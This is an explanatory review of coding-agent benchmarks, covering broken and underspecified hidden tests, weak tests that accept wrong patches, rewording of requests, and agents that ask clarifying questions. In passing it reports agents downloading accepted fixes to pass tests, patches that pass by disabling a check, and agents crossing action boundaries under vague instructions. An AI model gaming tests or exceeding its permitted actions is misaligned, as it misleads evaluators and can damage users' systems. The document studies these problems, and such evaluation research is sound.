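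This audit started from all 731 tasks, not only those a model had failed. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and picked out 286 suspect tasks. AI agents then investigated those, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers separately reviewed each of the 286 and judged 249 broken (34.1% of the 731). Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny, so the audit could have missed some faults.

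OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories:

- overly strict tests, which it had previously called too narrow
- underspecified prompts, which leave out something that the tests check and a reader couldn't reasonably infer (previously "too wide" tests)
- low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass
- misleading prompts, which point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests

This was again a developer's own audit, but a team that included one of SWE-Bench Pro's original authors later found even more to correct. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. More than half of these 480 tasks had faults in the grading software or its setup. In 141, the tests required something that the instructions didn't state.

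One task was to make a security scanner called vuls list the applications on a Mac. If the scanner couldn't read an application's name, it was supposed to use the name of the application's folder. Models reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample", and no system passed. Dan and colleagues then added the rule about removing ".app" and left the test unchanged. All five systems they reran passed, so the systems could evidently do the programming and had lacked only the rule. Adding requirements can go too far, though, and the team also had to rewrite 18 tasks whose instructions gave away parts of the solution or the tests.

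If the engineers in the July audit were right, the best model must have passed many broken tasks. Its pass rate of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, and the engineers judged only 482 sound, so at least 105 of its passes were on tasks they judged broken. Low coverage was the main fault in about 69 tasks, which leaves at least 36 passes on tasks whose other faults should have made them hard to pass from the instructions alone. The model may have looked up some of the answers, since Dan and colleagues found that agents with internet access sometimes downloaded the accepted fix. It could also have correctly guessed what some of the tests required.

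### Three ways to supply a missing detail

A model that passes an underspecified item without looking up the answer has usually supplied a detail that nobody gave it. It may have recalled the fix, or predicted the conventions of the project or of the benchmark. It may also have guessed luckily, but that is unlikely for something like an exact warning message.

In the pylint item, a model that had read the pull request in training could have memorized the name `get_annotation`. A model that had never seen it might instead predict the name and location from the project's conventions. Pyreverse keeps small helper functions in a file called `utils`, and one of them is called `get_visibility`, so the model could put the new code in the same file under a similar name.

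A model could also have learned habits from the way these benchmarks work. Their tests come from accepted pull requests and sometimes call new helper functions directly, so a model might pass more tests by writing many small helpers with obvious names, even in projects that don't organise their code that way. It might also pass more by fixing nearby faults that the issue doesn't mention, since the original developers may have fixed them too. Someone who wanted a small change could find the extra code a nuisance.

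Predicting a project's conventions is part of an engineer's job, because other people have to read and maintain the code. In the scikit-learn item, an experienced contributor might well realise that a setting with no effect calls for a deprecation warning, a notice that the setting will be removed. But the contributor could not work out the exact sentence in the test from experience.

You can't tell from a pass how a model supplied a detail that the task left out. Suppose three models each write working code for 90% of a set of underspecified items and supply the missing detail in half of those cases, so all three score 45%. One relies on recall, another on the project's conventions, and the third on the benchmark's conventions. Only the model that relies on the project's conventions is likely to do as well on a company's private code.

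A model's written reasoning sometimes hints at how it passed a hidden test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, requires a new setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 noted that Django had added `edit_only` in about version 4.1, which matches the release notes. A present-day Django developer might know this too, but it helps only because the task is set in the past. For a new bug, the release notes describing the fix wouldn't exist yet.

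Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much models depend on familiar material. They disguised each project by renaming its files and functions, rearranging and rewriting some of its code, and rewording the issue, while keeping the program's behaviour the same. Models' resolution rates on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The same disguise didn't lower resolution rates on tasks created after the models' release, so it probably doesn't make tasks harder in general. It may have kept models from recalling fixes, from using what they had learned about the project, or both. For example, a model that has learned what Django's `QuerySet` does can't use that knowledge if the code now calls it `LedgerSuite`.

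Recall also varies between models. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build whole programs from a specification, measured how much of each model's code matched the public original in runs of 12 tokens (words or symbols). The highest overlap was 98% for Claude Fable 5 and 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Aggarwal and Hu's figures roughly show how many points depend on unstated details. The top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified resolved an average of 31% of the 117 flagged items, compared with 88% of the others. On average, each submission resolved about 36 flagged items, which adds 7 percentage points to its score. Author habits probably account for only part of this, because some passes must come from recall or from reading the project well, and some required details may have been the natural choice anyway.

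Strict tests may lower these submissions' scores by more than that. Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the flagged tests wherever they required something the issue left open, then reran 2,186 patches (submitted code changes) that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. Of these, 61% passed. Loosening even a fair test lets more patches through, so the researchers also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those items passed. Counting every newly passing patch on the flagged items as correct would add between 33 and 60 items to each submission's total, or up to 12 points. The researchers treat this as an upper limit, since some of those patches are probably wrong.

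### Tests that accept wrong fixes

Hidden tests can also be too weak. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined three coding agents' patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, an average of 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

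They then used a language model to write tests that would expose differences between a patch and the accepted fix, and found differences in 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand, judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. They estimate that wrong patches raised the agents' resolution rates by about 6 points.

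One wrong patch was for SymPy, a mathematics library that rejects points with imaginary coordinates. Under one setting, SymPy was also rejecting ordinary points. The patch turned off the check under that setting, so SymPy accepted ordinary points and the hidden tests passed. But SymPy then also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which it should have rejected.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for about half of SWE-bench Verified. These rejected 19.78% of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. However, some of the rejected patches may have been reasonable. One task is to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The stronger test uses a password that isn't text, which 25 of the patches couldn't handle. The issue doesn't mention such passwords, so the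 new test could be too broad. Yu and colleagues did try to remove tests that were tied too closely to the accepted fix.

*TestJack* (2026) found a similar difficulty on the coding benchmark DeepSWE. In 29 of the benchmark's 113 tasks, the prompt omits a requirement, and most of the models with passing attempts skipped it. An extra test can enforce the requirement, but it is hard to call an attempt wrong for missing it when the prompt didn't state it.

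Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, use the term "outcome validity" for the principle that an agent should pass if, and only if, it has completed the task. Tests that are too strict or too weak both violate it, and their effects on a score can offset each other. A model with a resolution rate of 75% might have lost 8 points to strict tests and gained 8 from weak ones, in which case its total would be right even though the tests misgraded 16% of the items.

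The studies of wrong patches don't show that models have learned how little the tests check, because an agent that misunderstood the bug could produce the same patches.

Passing the tests is also weak evidence that a project would accept the code. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing patches that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written for SWE-bench Verified. METR adjusted this figure for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. It doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on the agents' ability, because the agents had no chance to revise their work in response to the maintainers' objections, as a human developer could.

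## What happens when the same coding task is worded as a user would word it

People who post an issue on GitHub often explain their problem in detail because the maintainers know nothing about it. People who use a coding agent are usually already working in the project and may just type an instruction. If a model does well partly because it has learned to work from full reports, its score should fall when it gets the same task as a bare instruction. Kim and colleagues tested this with RealSWE, which changes the text of the request but keeps the project's code, the accepted fix and the hidden tests.

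### How real requests differ from benchmark issues

The real requests came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while using coding agents. Kim and colleagues took the first request in each session and kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or help with a bug. They discarded 871 of these, mostly because a language model had written the text or a tool had added text to it. That left 718 requests that people had written themselves. The researchers compared these with 1,229 problems, which were all the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro except two that were neither bug fixes nor feature requests.

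GPT-5.4 sorted the contents of each text by type. For bug reports, the types were the problem statement (what goes wrong, including any error message), the desired behaviour (what should happen instead), steps to reproduce the bug, details of the software environment, and anything else. For feature requests, they were the requested feature, the motivation for it, and anything else.

| | Real requests | Benchmark problems |
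| --- | --- | --- |
| Only a problem statement, or that plus miscellaneous details | 88% | 7% |
| Only a problem statement | 64.2% | 2.5% |
| Bug fixes that include the desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bug fixes that include steps to reproduce | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug fixes that include environment details | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Feature requests that include a motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% |

The tone differed too. About 87% of the real requests were casual, while 94% of the benchmark problems were formal.

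A request that contains only a problem statement can still be long. The real requests averaged 1,427 characters, perhaps because some people pasted in long error messages, while the averages for SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and two similar benchmarks ranged from 1,672 to 2,776. The comparison leaves out anything users typed later in the session, so it understates how much they told the agent overall.

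### How RealSWE rewrites a task

Kim and colleagues wanted to remove information from issues one type at a time, so they needed issues that contained every type. They found 302, plus 101 bug reports that lacked only environment details, which they filled in from the container (a packaged copy of the project and the software it needs) where the agent would work. A quality check removed 22 tasks, leaving 381 (192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests). These tasks were harder than the ones left out. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 53.9% of them from the original text, compared with 63.0% of the others.

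Each task became a set of related versions. GPT-5.4 first labeled every sentence by the type of information it contained, without changing the wording. It then rewrote the text in the style most common in SWE-chat, which was casual, confident, phrased as instructions and without the word "I". It was told to leave code, error messages and file paths exactly as they were.

One of the rewritten requests begins "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing" and then gives the warning from Sphinx, a program that builds documentation. The request does not specify whether Sphinx should treat the two spellings as separate terms or merge them.

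The rewrites seem accurate. Two people checked a sample of 100 and concluded that 99 had kept everything in the original. A second language model checked every rewrite and found no serious loss of information.

For the main test, the researchers used one version of each task. Nearly three-quarters of the tasks had only a problem statement, and the rest also had miscellaneous details, roughly the same proportions as in SWE-chat.

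### Scores on the realistic requests

Seven models attempted every task three times with the original text and three times with the realistic request. They all used the same simple agent program, which lets a model run commands in the project. The table gives average resolution rates, with changes in percentage points.

| | Original text | Realistic request | Change | Change on bug fixes | Change on features |
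| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

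Every model did worse on the realistic requests, by an average of 6.4 points (9.1 on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests). Most models took slightly more steps, about 2% on average, so they did little extra exploring to make up for the missing information.

When the tasks were reworded, MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, passing Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Kim and colleagues report that it gained a statistically significant 3.7 points relative to Qwen (p = .04), counting a task as solved if the model solved it in at least two of three runs. By the averages in the table, the gain was only 1.5 points. Seven models also make 21 possible pairs, so a result like this in one chosen pair could easily be chance.

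### Separating the wording from the information

To find out why scores fell, Kim and colleagues tested the two DeepSeek and two MiMo models on more versions of each task. They first reworded the full text casually without leaving anything out. They then removed one type of information at a time until only the problem statement was left.

| Change to the request | Bug fixes | Feature requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
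| Reword casually, keeping all the information | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| Remove miscellaneous details and, for bugs, environment details and steps to reproduce | −1.8 | +0.7 |
| Remove the desired behaviour (bugs) or motivation (features) | −8.0 | −3.4 |
| Total change in points, averaged over four models | −9.8 | −4.5 |

Casual wording had no statistically significant effect on any of the four models, for either bug fixes or feature requests. The evidence of no effect is weaker for feature requests, where the changes ranged from −3.9 to +0.7 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 95% interval on those tasks ran from −8.8 to +3.6 points, so a loss of several points is possible.

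Removing the desired behaviour from bug-fix requests lowered all four models' scores by 7.1 to 8.9 points. The researchers repeated this comparison on the DeepSeek models with other combinations of information in the request, and the loss was always between 6.4 and 10.4 points. Removing the motivation from feature requests had a clear effect only on DeepSeek V4 Flash, which lost 7.1 points. Kim and colleagues suggest that motivation matters less because a feature request already describes the behaviour the user wants.

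How the researchers built the tasks affects two of these results. Removing environment details was unlikely to matter much when they came from the agent's own container, because the agent could look them up there.

The 8-point loss may overestimate what users lose by not stating the desired behaviour. SWE-Bench Pro has added requirements that describe the behaviour its hidden tests check. Kim and colleagues merged these into each issue before sorting its contents, so removing the desired behaviour probably removed many of them too. About 45% of the 381 tasks are not in Python, and these must come from SWE-Bench Pro because SWE-bench Verified contains only Python projects. On those tasks, the models may have lost a guide to the tests as well as an ordinary description of what the user wanted.

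### A different result on complete bug reports

In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) removed information from 65 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, which has no added requirements. They labelled the text by hand and chose reports that contained all the main types of information, including suggested fixes and hints about where the fault was. Three models (GPT-5-mini, MiniMax M2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) attempted each version three times.

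The researchers measured the effect on the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An odds ratio of 1 would mean removing the information made no difference.

| Information removed | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected behaviour and steps to reproduce | 0.82 | 0.56 to 1.21 |
| Location of the fault | 0.78 | 0.53 to 1.14 |
| Suggested fixes | 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
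| Location and suggested fixes | 0.42 | 0.29 to 0.61 |
| All of the above | 0.38 | 0.27 to 0.56 |

Removing the expected behaviour and steps to reproduce had no statistically significant effect. Removing them lowered the odds ratio only from 0.42 to 0.38, even after the researchers had removed the location and the suggested fixes. Those fixes could otherwise have made up for the loss, since a fix usually implies what the program should do.

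This result doesn't refute RealSWE's. The study is small, and its interval for expected behaviour is wide enough to include a real loss. Also, only 65 of the 441 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified are this complete. Still, the result gives some reason to think that SWE-Bench Pro's added requirements account for part of the 8 points. Calculating the loss separately for RealSWE's tasks from each benchmark would test this.

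Both studies found that some information matters much more than the rest. Bruno and colleagues separately analyzed all 441 reports and found that longer reports were associated with lower odds of success, even after adjusting for task difficulty and fix size. Longer reports may describe more complicated bugs, so this doesn't show that extra text does harm.

### Whether learned habits caused the fall

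Casual wording had only a small effect, which is good evidence that these models don't depend heavily on the formal tone of GitHub issues. It is weaker evidence about other habits of wording, because GPT-5.4's rewrites were meant to preserve each issue's meaning and could have kept phrases that happen to predict the accepted fix.

The drop in scores when information is missing is harder to interpret. The models could have learned to rely on complete reports, or the reports could simply lack a description of what the program should do.

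We can't separate these explanations without results from engineers, and Kim and colleagues didn't give engineers the same requests. If capable engineers would lose only 1 point, habit accounts for 5.4 points of the models' average loss, but if they would also lose 6.4 points, habit accounts for none of it.

Engineers would almost certainly lose some points, because the hidden tests still match the fuller issue and can fail code based on another reasonable reading of the short request.

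Keeping the original tests can also hide learned habits, because a model that knows what the benchmark's authors usually accept can still fill in details missing from the reworded task. Its score would then fall less than that of an equally skilled model without this knowledge. The knowledge wouldn't help a user who wanted different behaviour, but RealSWE can't detect this because it still marks answers with the original tests.

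The similar losses across models fit the simpler explanation. The seven models come from five developers, and each model lost between 10% and 16% of its original score. One might expect more variation if the loss depended mainly on how closely each developer had fitted its model to benchmark issues. This is weak evidence, though, because all five developers may have trained on much the same material.

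RealSWE also doesn't show how the strongest models would do. Kim and colleagues list GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 among the leading systems they didn't test. The agents had to work from a single message, so they couldn't ask the user for missing information.

### Added hints and a newer model

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) tests GPT 5.6 Luna, which belongs to a model family missing from RealSWE. The researchers added hints to issues to measure how much a model gains from information that the issue leaves out. They did not compare formal issues with users' requests. They used 68 SWE-Bench Pro tasks in which the hidden tests and the accepted fix share names that were new to the project, much like the `get_annotation` function in the pylint item.

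Without hints, Luna solved 38 of the 68 tasks (55.9%). With hints that gave the name of each new function or other element, any new file it belonged in and the inputs it took, Luna solved 50 (73.5%). The same hints also helped two weaker models, raising DeepSeek V4 Flash from 10.3% to 29.4% and MiniMax M2.5 from 2.9% to 14.7%.

The size of Luna's gain is uncertain because Luna attempted each task only once with each kind of hint. It solved 45 tasks when the researchers added a one-sentence description to the hints, and 39 when they also added a longer one. More information shouldn't normally make a task harder, so either the descriptions distracted Luna or some of these differences are due to chance. On three other sets of Python tasks, the hints without descriptions changed Luna's score by no more than two tasks.

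These results suggest that a newer model can still depend heavily on details it isn't given, at least on SWE-Bench Pro. An engineer would often need the same details to match a name that exists only in the accepted fix and its tests, so the results are not evidence of a learned habit.

### Rewriting questions in 1,200 voices

Wording had larger effects in an earlier study, where models answered tasks without an agent program. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite items from three benchmarks as different people might write them. CoQA contains short questions about a passage, CosmosQA contains four-option questions that test common sense, and DS-1000 contains data-science coding tasks.

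The researchers created 1,200 personas, or short descriptions of imaginary people, by combining 100 basic descriptions, such as "A tour guide in Minnesota", with 12 attributes, such as being elderly or not having finished high school. They also had the items rewritten in standard American English, which helps separate the effect of a persona's style from the effect of rewriting.

They tested ten models with up to 109 billion parameters and compared the highest-scoring quarter of personas with the lowest-scoring quarter. They describe the average differences as 20 percentage points on CoQA, 11 on CosmosQA and 28 on DS-1000. However, their charts show relative changes, and the differences in points appear to be much smaller. For example, Qwen-3-32b's accuracy on DS-1000 fell from 18% to 12%, which is a third of its score but only 6 points. Its accuracy on CosmosQA fell from 78% to 73%. One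 model, Phi-4, was fairly stable on all three benchmarks.

Comparing the best personas with the worst also exaggerates the effect, because some personas will score higher than others by luck. But luck can't explain all of it, because personas that lowered one model's score on CoQA usually lowered the other models' scores too. The average correlation between models was .84 on CoQA, .44 on DS-1000 and only .07 on CosmosQA, so much of the difference between personas on CosmosQA may be chance.

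Truong and colleagues also estimated that rewording could move a model by up to 19 places on the public DS-1000 leaderboard. They assumed that the other models would keep their original scores, which is unlikely because the same personas tended to lower several models' scores at once. Among the ten models they tested, most moved only one or two places.

### Whether the rewrites kept their meaning

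A high correlation between models doesn't prove that style caused the losses. All ten models received the same rewritten texts, so a rewrite that lost an important fact would lower all their scores.

To prevent this, Truong and colleagues told the rewriting models to keep the key information and add nothing new, and they read 60 of the most extreme examples from each benchmark. They also had a language model check whether each rewritten text still supported the correct answers. A text stayed in the study if it passed this check for at least 75% of its questions, so some questions could have become unanswerable. This probably didn't matter much, because the results were similar when they kept only the questions that passed.

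The check could make mistakes. The researchers tested it on CoQA answers they had deliberately made wrong. Of the two models that did the checking, Gemma-3-27b accepted 13% of the wrong answers and Qwen-3-32b accepted none.

Rewording a passage can remove details. In an example from the paper, the original CoQA passage has a visitor's daughter buying the house next door "last October", while a rewrite by one of the lowest-scoring personas has her buying it "a while back". No one could answer a question about the month of the purchase from the rewrite. The rewrite also changed "iPad" to "tablet", which keeps most of the meaning. But a model that answers "tablet", as its passage does, might still lose credit because CoQA's scoring compares the words of an answer with a reference answer.

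The results on DS-1000, where wording seemed to matter most, are more open to doubt. It is harder to judge whether a text supports a piece of code than whether it supports a date, and the researchers tested the checking models only on CoQA. They also didn't tell the rewriting model to leave code and error messages unchanged, as the instructions for RealSWE did. Some of the rewritten questions may therefore have been harder to solve for reasons other than style.

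The two studies could both be right even if every rewrite were accurate. RealSWE measured the average effect of one casual style, whereas the persona study's largest differences come from comparing extremes among 1,200 styles. RealSWE's models could also inspect the project and run its code, which gave them other ways to work out what a casually worded request meant.

The persona results don't fit a simple preference for the benchmark authors' style either. On CoQA, the highest-scoring personas wrote at about a US eleventh-grade reading level (11.5), and the lowest-scoring ones at about an eighth-grade level (8.1). The original passages are at 8.8, closer to the lowest-scoring personas. The lowest-scoring personas also used more words expressing uncertainty than the highest-scoring ones did, and the original passages contain even more.

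## What a capable engineer does with a poorly framed request

RealSWE showed that coding models lose points when a request leaves things out, but it didn't show how many points engineers would lose. That number depends on what is wrong with the request. Some bad requests only need patient reading, some need a decision from the person who sent them, and some ask for the wrong thing.

### One bug report framed badly in five ways

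Suppose a shop's software writes each day's orders to a file for its courier, and the program crashes on any order without a phone number. A good report would give the error message and say which orders cause the crash. It would also say that the file should still include those orders, with the phone column blank. Here are five worse versions:

| What is wrong | What the user types |
| --- | --- |
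| Clumsy but complete | "courier export dies, KeyError phone, its orders where ppl gave no number, keep them in + leave that column blank" |
| Missing a recoverable fact | "The courier export crashes on some orders. Keep every order in the file and leave missing values blank." |
| Missing a decision only the user can make | "The courier export crashes on orders with no phone number. Please fix it." |
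| Contradictory | "The courier export crashes on orders with no phone number. Every order must be in the file, and every row must have the customer's number." |
| Based on a false diagnosis | "The database keeps losing phone numbers, which crashes the courier export. Make it retry until it gets the number." |

The clumsy version contains all the information in the good report, so an engineer can start work immediately. A model that depended on the formal wording of benchmark issues might misread it, but this is probably rare, since casual wording alone made little difference in RealSWE.

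When the user doesn't say which orders cause the crash, an engineer can run the export on a copy of the data and find out. Asking would waste the user's time. A model that has learned to expect an error trace in every report might instead edit the file that seems most likely to be at fault, without reproducing the crash. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that two Claude Sonnet models explored the code before asking questions, and asked only about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek-v2 and Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately, including about details that were in the code.

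"Please fix it" leaves open what should happen to an order with no phone number. The program could leave the column blank, leave the order out, or stop and list the orders that need attention. An engineer would check how the shop's other exports treat missing values, because a consistent convention might answer the question. But the courier may reject rows without a number, and the engineer can't learn that from the shop's code, so they should ask. If nobody is available, the engineer can choose the option that would do the least damage if wrong, and tell the user about the assumption. A model relying on author habits would leave the column blank because benchmark authors usually want that, and might not mention the choice.

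*ClarEval* (2026) gives a smaller example, a request to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which order. CodeLlama-70B wrote code that sorted the list by ID in ascending order.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that users often omit details that seem obvious to them. The shop's owner may know that the courier phones every customer, and never think to mention it.

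The contradictory request can't be met for a customer who never gave a number. An engineer would point this out and ask which requirement matters more. A benchmark item has one accepted answer, so a model used to benchmarks might pick whichever requirement the benchmark's authors probably tested. It might even fill the column with zeros, which would stop the crash but give the courier a useless number.

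In the last version, the shop's checkout page lets customers leave the phone number out, so the database hasn't lost anything and the retry would never end. An engineer who looked at one of the failing orders would see this, tell the user, and suggest handling the missing number instead. A model relying on habits might add the retry. Every SWE-bench item comes from an accepted fix, so saying that the requested change would be a mistake is never the right response.

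### The safeguard that nobody requested

Capable engineers also add things that a request doesn't mention. In *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, Gabor describes asking GPT-5 mini for a minimal clone of Git, the program developers use to track versions of their files. The result passed some simple hidden tests, but he found several problems when he looked more closely. Two broke explicit instructions, and he considered another a defensible design choice.

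The remaining problem was that the program could commit and modify files outside the repository, the folder it was supposed to manage. A stranger's repository might then be able to overwrite unrelated files on the user's computer. Gabor's instructions hadn't forbidden access outside the repository. He then ran a stronger model, GPT-5.2-codex, "a couple times" with updated tests. It did better on average, but still allowed such access in 75% of runs, possibly three out of four.

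Gabor admits that if he were auditing the benchmark, he would call a test for this safeguard overly strict, because the instructions don't mention it. Benchmark authors usually fix this by adding the rule to the instructions. But if they do this for every constraint and edge case, the benchmark measures only whether a model can follow detailed instructions. Gabor argues that a useful replacement for a developer would have to supply many of these details itself. He wants benchmark authors to leave out requirements that would be obvious to a human developer and see which ones models miss.

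A reader replied that a reasonable developer might leave the safeguard out of a first version, especially without knowing what the program was for. The reader expected models to do much better if told the code was for a valuable commercial product. The word "minimal" strengthens this objection, since a developer could read it as a reason to leave things out.

Gabor's proposal would be fair only for requirements that engineers meet without being told. Nobody could infer the exact warning message that one of SWE-bench's too-narrow tests requires, but many engineers would probably think of keeping a version-control program inside its own folder. A benchmark author could give the same instructions to a group of engineers and test only for the safeguards that nearly all of them included. Gabor didn't do this, so his result doesn't show that GPT-5.2-codex did worse than an engineer would have.

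It also doesn't show why the model left the safeguard out. Training on tasks that state every tested requirement could teach a model that unstated safeguards aren't rewarded. The model might also have missed the risk, or decided that a minimal program didn't need the protection.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, 2026), a larger study, found a similar problem in agents that deploy and run software. When instructions were underspecified, between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary on what the agent should do. Agents were barely less likely to act when they had cues about how much damage an action could cause.

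### Hiding the details and letting the model ask

Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, with instructions to leave out so much that a coding agent couldn't solve the issue from the summary. On average, the summaries kept about 18% of the original words.

Each model worked under three conditions. In the Full condition, it received the original issue and the developers' discussion of it. In the Hidden condition, it received only the summary and had no one to ask. In the Interaction condition, it received the summary and could question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, who had the full issue, the discussion and the names of the files to change. The prompt told the model that the user was holding back useful details and instructed it to ask for them.

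Asking helped all six models, raising resolution rates by up to 74% relative to the Hidden condition. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered the most, reaching 89% of its Full score, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

The researchers also tested whether models could tell when they needed to ask. They gave each model either the full issue or the summary, with one of three prompts. The neutral prompt told the model to ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest said that success depended on having all the details. The table shows how often each model failed to ask when it had only the summary, and then how often it asked when it had the full issue.

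| | Neutral prompt | Moderate encouragement | Strong encouragement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 9% / 24% | 10% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 0% | 90% / 2% | 66% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% / 30% | 83% / 8% | 94% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 9% / 95% | 6% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

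Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to ask about 81% of the summaries with the neutral prompt but only 9% with moderate encouragement to ask. The prompt change can't have taught it to recognise missing information, so it must already have been able to recognise many of the gaps. Llama mostly asked more often, whether or not it needed to. Even Sonnet 4's results may overstate its ability, because the summaries were so short and vague that they should have been easy to tell from full issues.

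Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tried giving the job of noticing gaps to a separate agent. It watches the main agent's work for signs of missing information, while the main agent explores and edits the code. They tested this on another underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified. Vaughan (2026), in *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, gives these resolution rates from a June revision of the paper:

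| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Underspecified issue, no questions | 54.8% | not given |
| Underspecified issue, one agent that can ask | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Underspecified issue, with a separate agent watching for gaps | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Full issue | 70.4% | 72.8% |

With the separate agent, Claude came within a point of its score on the full issues. According to Vaughan, it asked questions on 68.8% of tasks, about three per task. On the tasks where it didn't ask, it resolved 76.9%, compared with 77.6% when it couldn't ask, so it lost little by not asking. These figures imply that on the tasks where it did ask, the ability to ask raised its resolution rate from about 44% to 66%.

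Kimi asked questions on 87% of tasks and averaged 8.7 questions. Its final score was the same as Claude's, but its user would have had to answer far more questions.

These results show that the same model can recover most of the lost points when the surrounding program handles questions differently. The method may still miss important gaps. *CONTRA* (2026) finds that both this method and direct prompting often miss necessary questions, though the paper presents a competing method.

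### Working through a conversation

Users of coding agents often discuss a task over several messages. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) turns the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks into conversations. Each begins with a short request based on the issue's title, with the important details removed. Llama 3.3 70B plays the user. It is given the full issue but not the solution or the tests, and it checks its replies for mistakes such as claiming to have run code.

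They compared OpenHands with a version that Vijayvargiya and colleagues had designed to ask questions. Their own agent also keeps a list of the information it needs, such as the expected behaviour, and marks each entry "unknown" until it has an answer.

| | OpenHands | Version designed to ask | Agent with a list of unknowns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 34.3% | 54.2% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 54.6% | 58.0% |
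| Devstral 2 Small | 26.8% | 42.2% | 38.6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder (30B) | 23.2% | 25.4% | 32.3% |

GPT-5 did much better than GPT-5-mini in ordinary OpenHands, but the two did about equally well in the programs that encouraged questions. In one conversation, GPT-5 asked a long list of questions and the user answered only two. GPT-5 didn't ask again about invalid inputs and wrote code that ignored them, though the user wanted the code to raise an error.

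King and Flanigan then reran their agent on 50 tasks and answered each of its questions by saying the user was unavailable. GPT-5-mini's score fell by 28 points, GPT-5's by 14, Qwen's by 12 and Devstral's by 10. As in RealSWE, a small fall isn't necessarily a good sign, because knowing what the benchmark's authors accept can limit the loss. A model could also lose little here because it had made poor use of the user's answers when it had them.

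*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) makes the user harder to work with. It takes 25 tasks from each of three coding benchmarks and models the user on a common type in the SWE-chat sessions, an experienced developer who starts with a vague request and then criticises the work one point at a time. The simulated user can inspect the agent's code before replying. The final code must still pass the original benchmark's checks.

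The researchers also tried a milder simulated user that wasn't given the detailed instructions on how to behave. In the paper's example, this user gives nearly the whole specification in the first message. The table shows resolution rates on the 75 tasks.

| | Full instructions at the start | Mild user | Demanding user (played by Opus 4.7) | Demanding user (played by GPT 5.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
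| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% | 17.6% |

Opus 4.8 scored 29.3% with the mild user and 22.7% with the demanding one, but the difference is only five tasks, and each figure comes from a single run. When GPT 5.5 played the demanding user, Opus scored 30.7%, higher than with the mild user. So which model played the user mattered at least as much as how demanding the user was.

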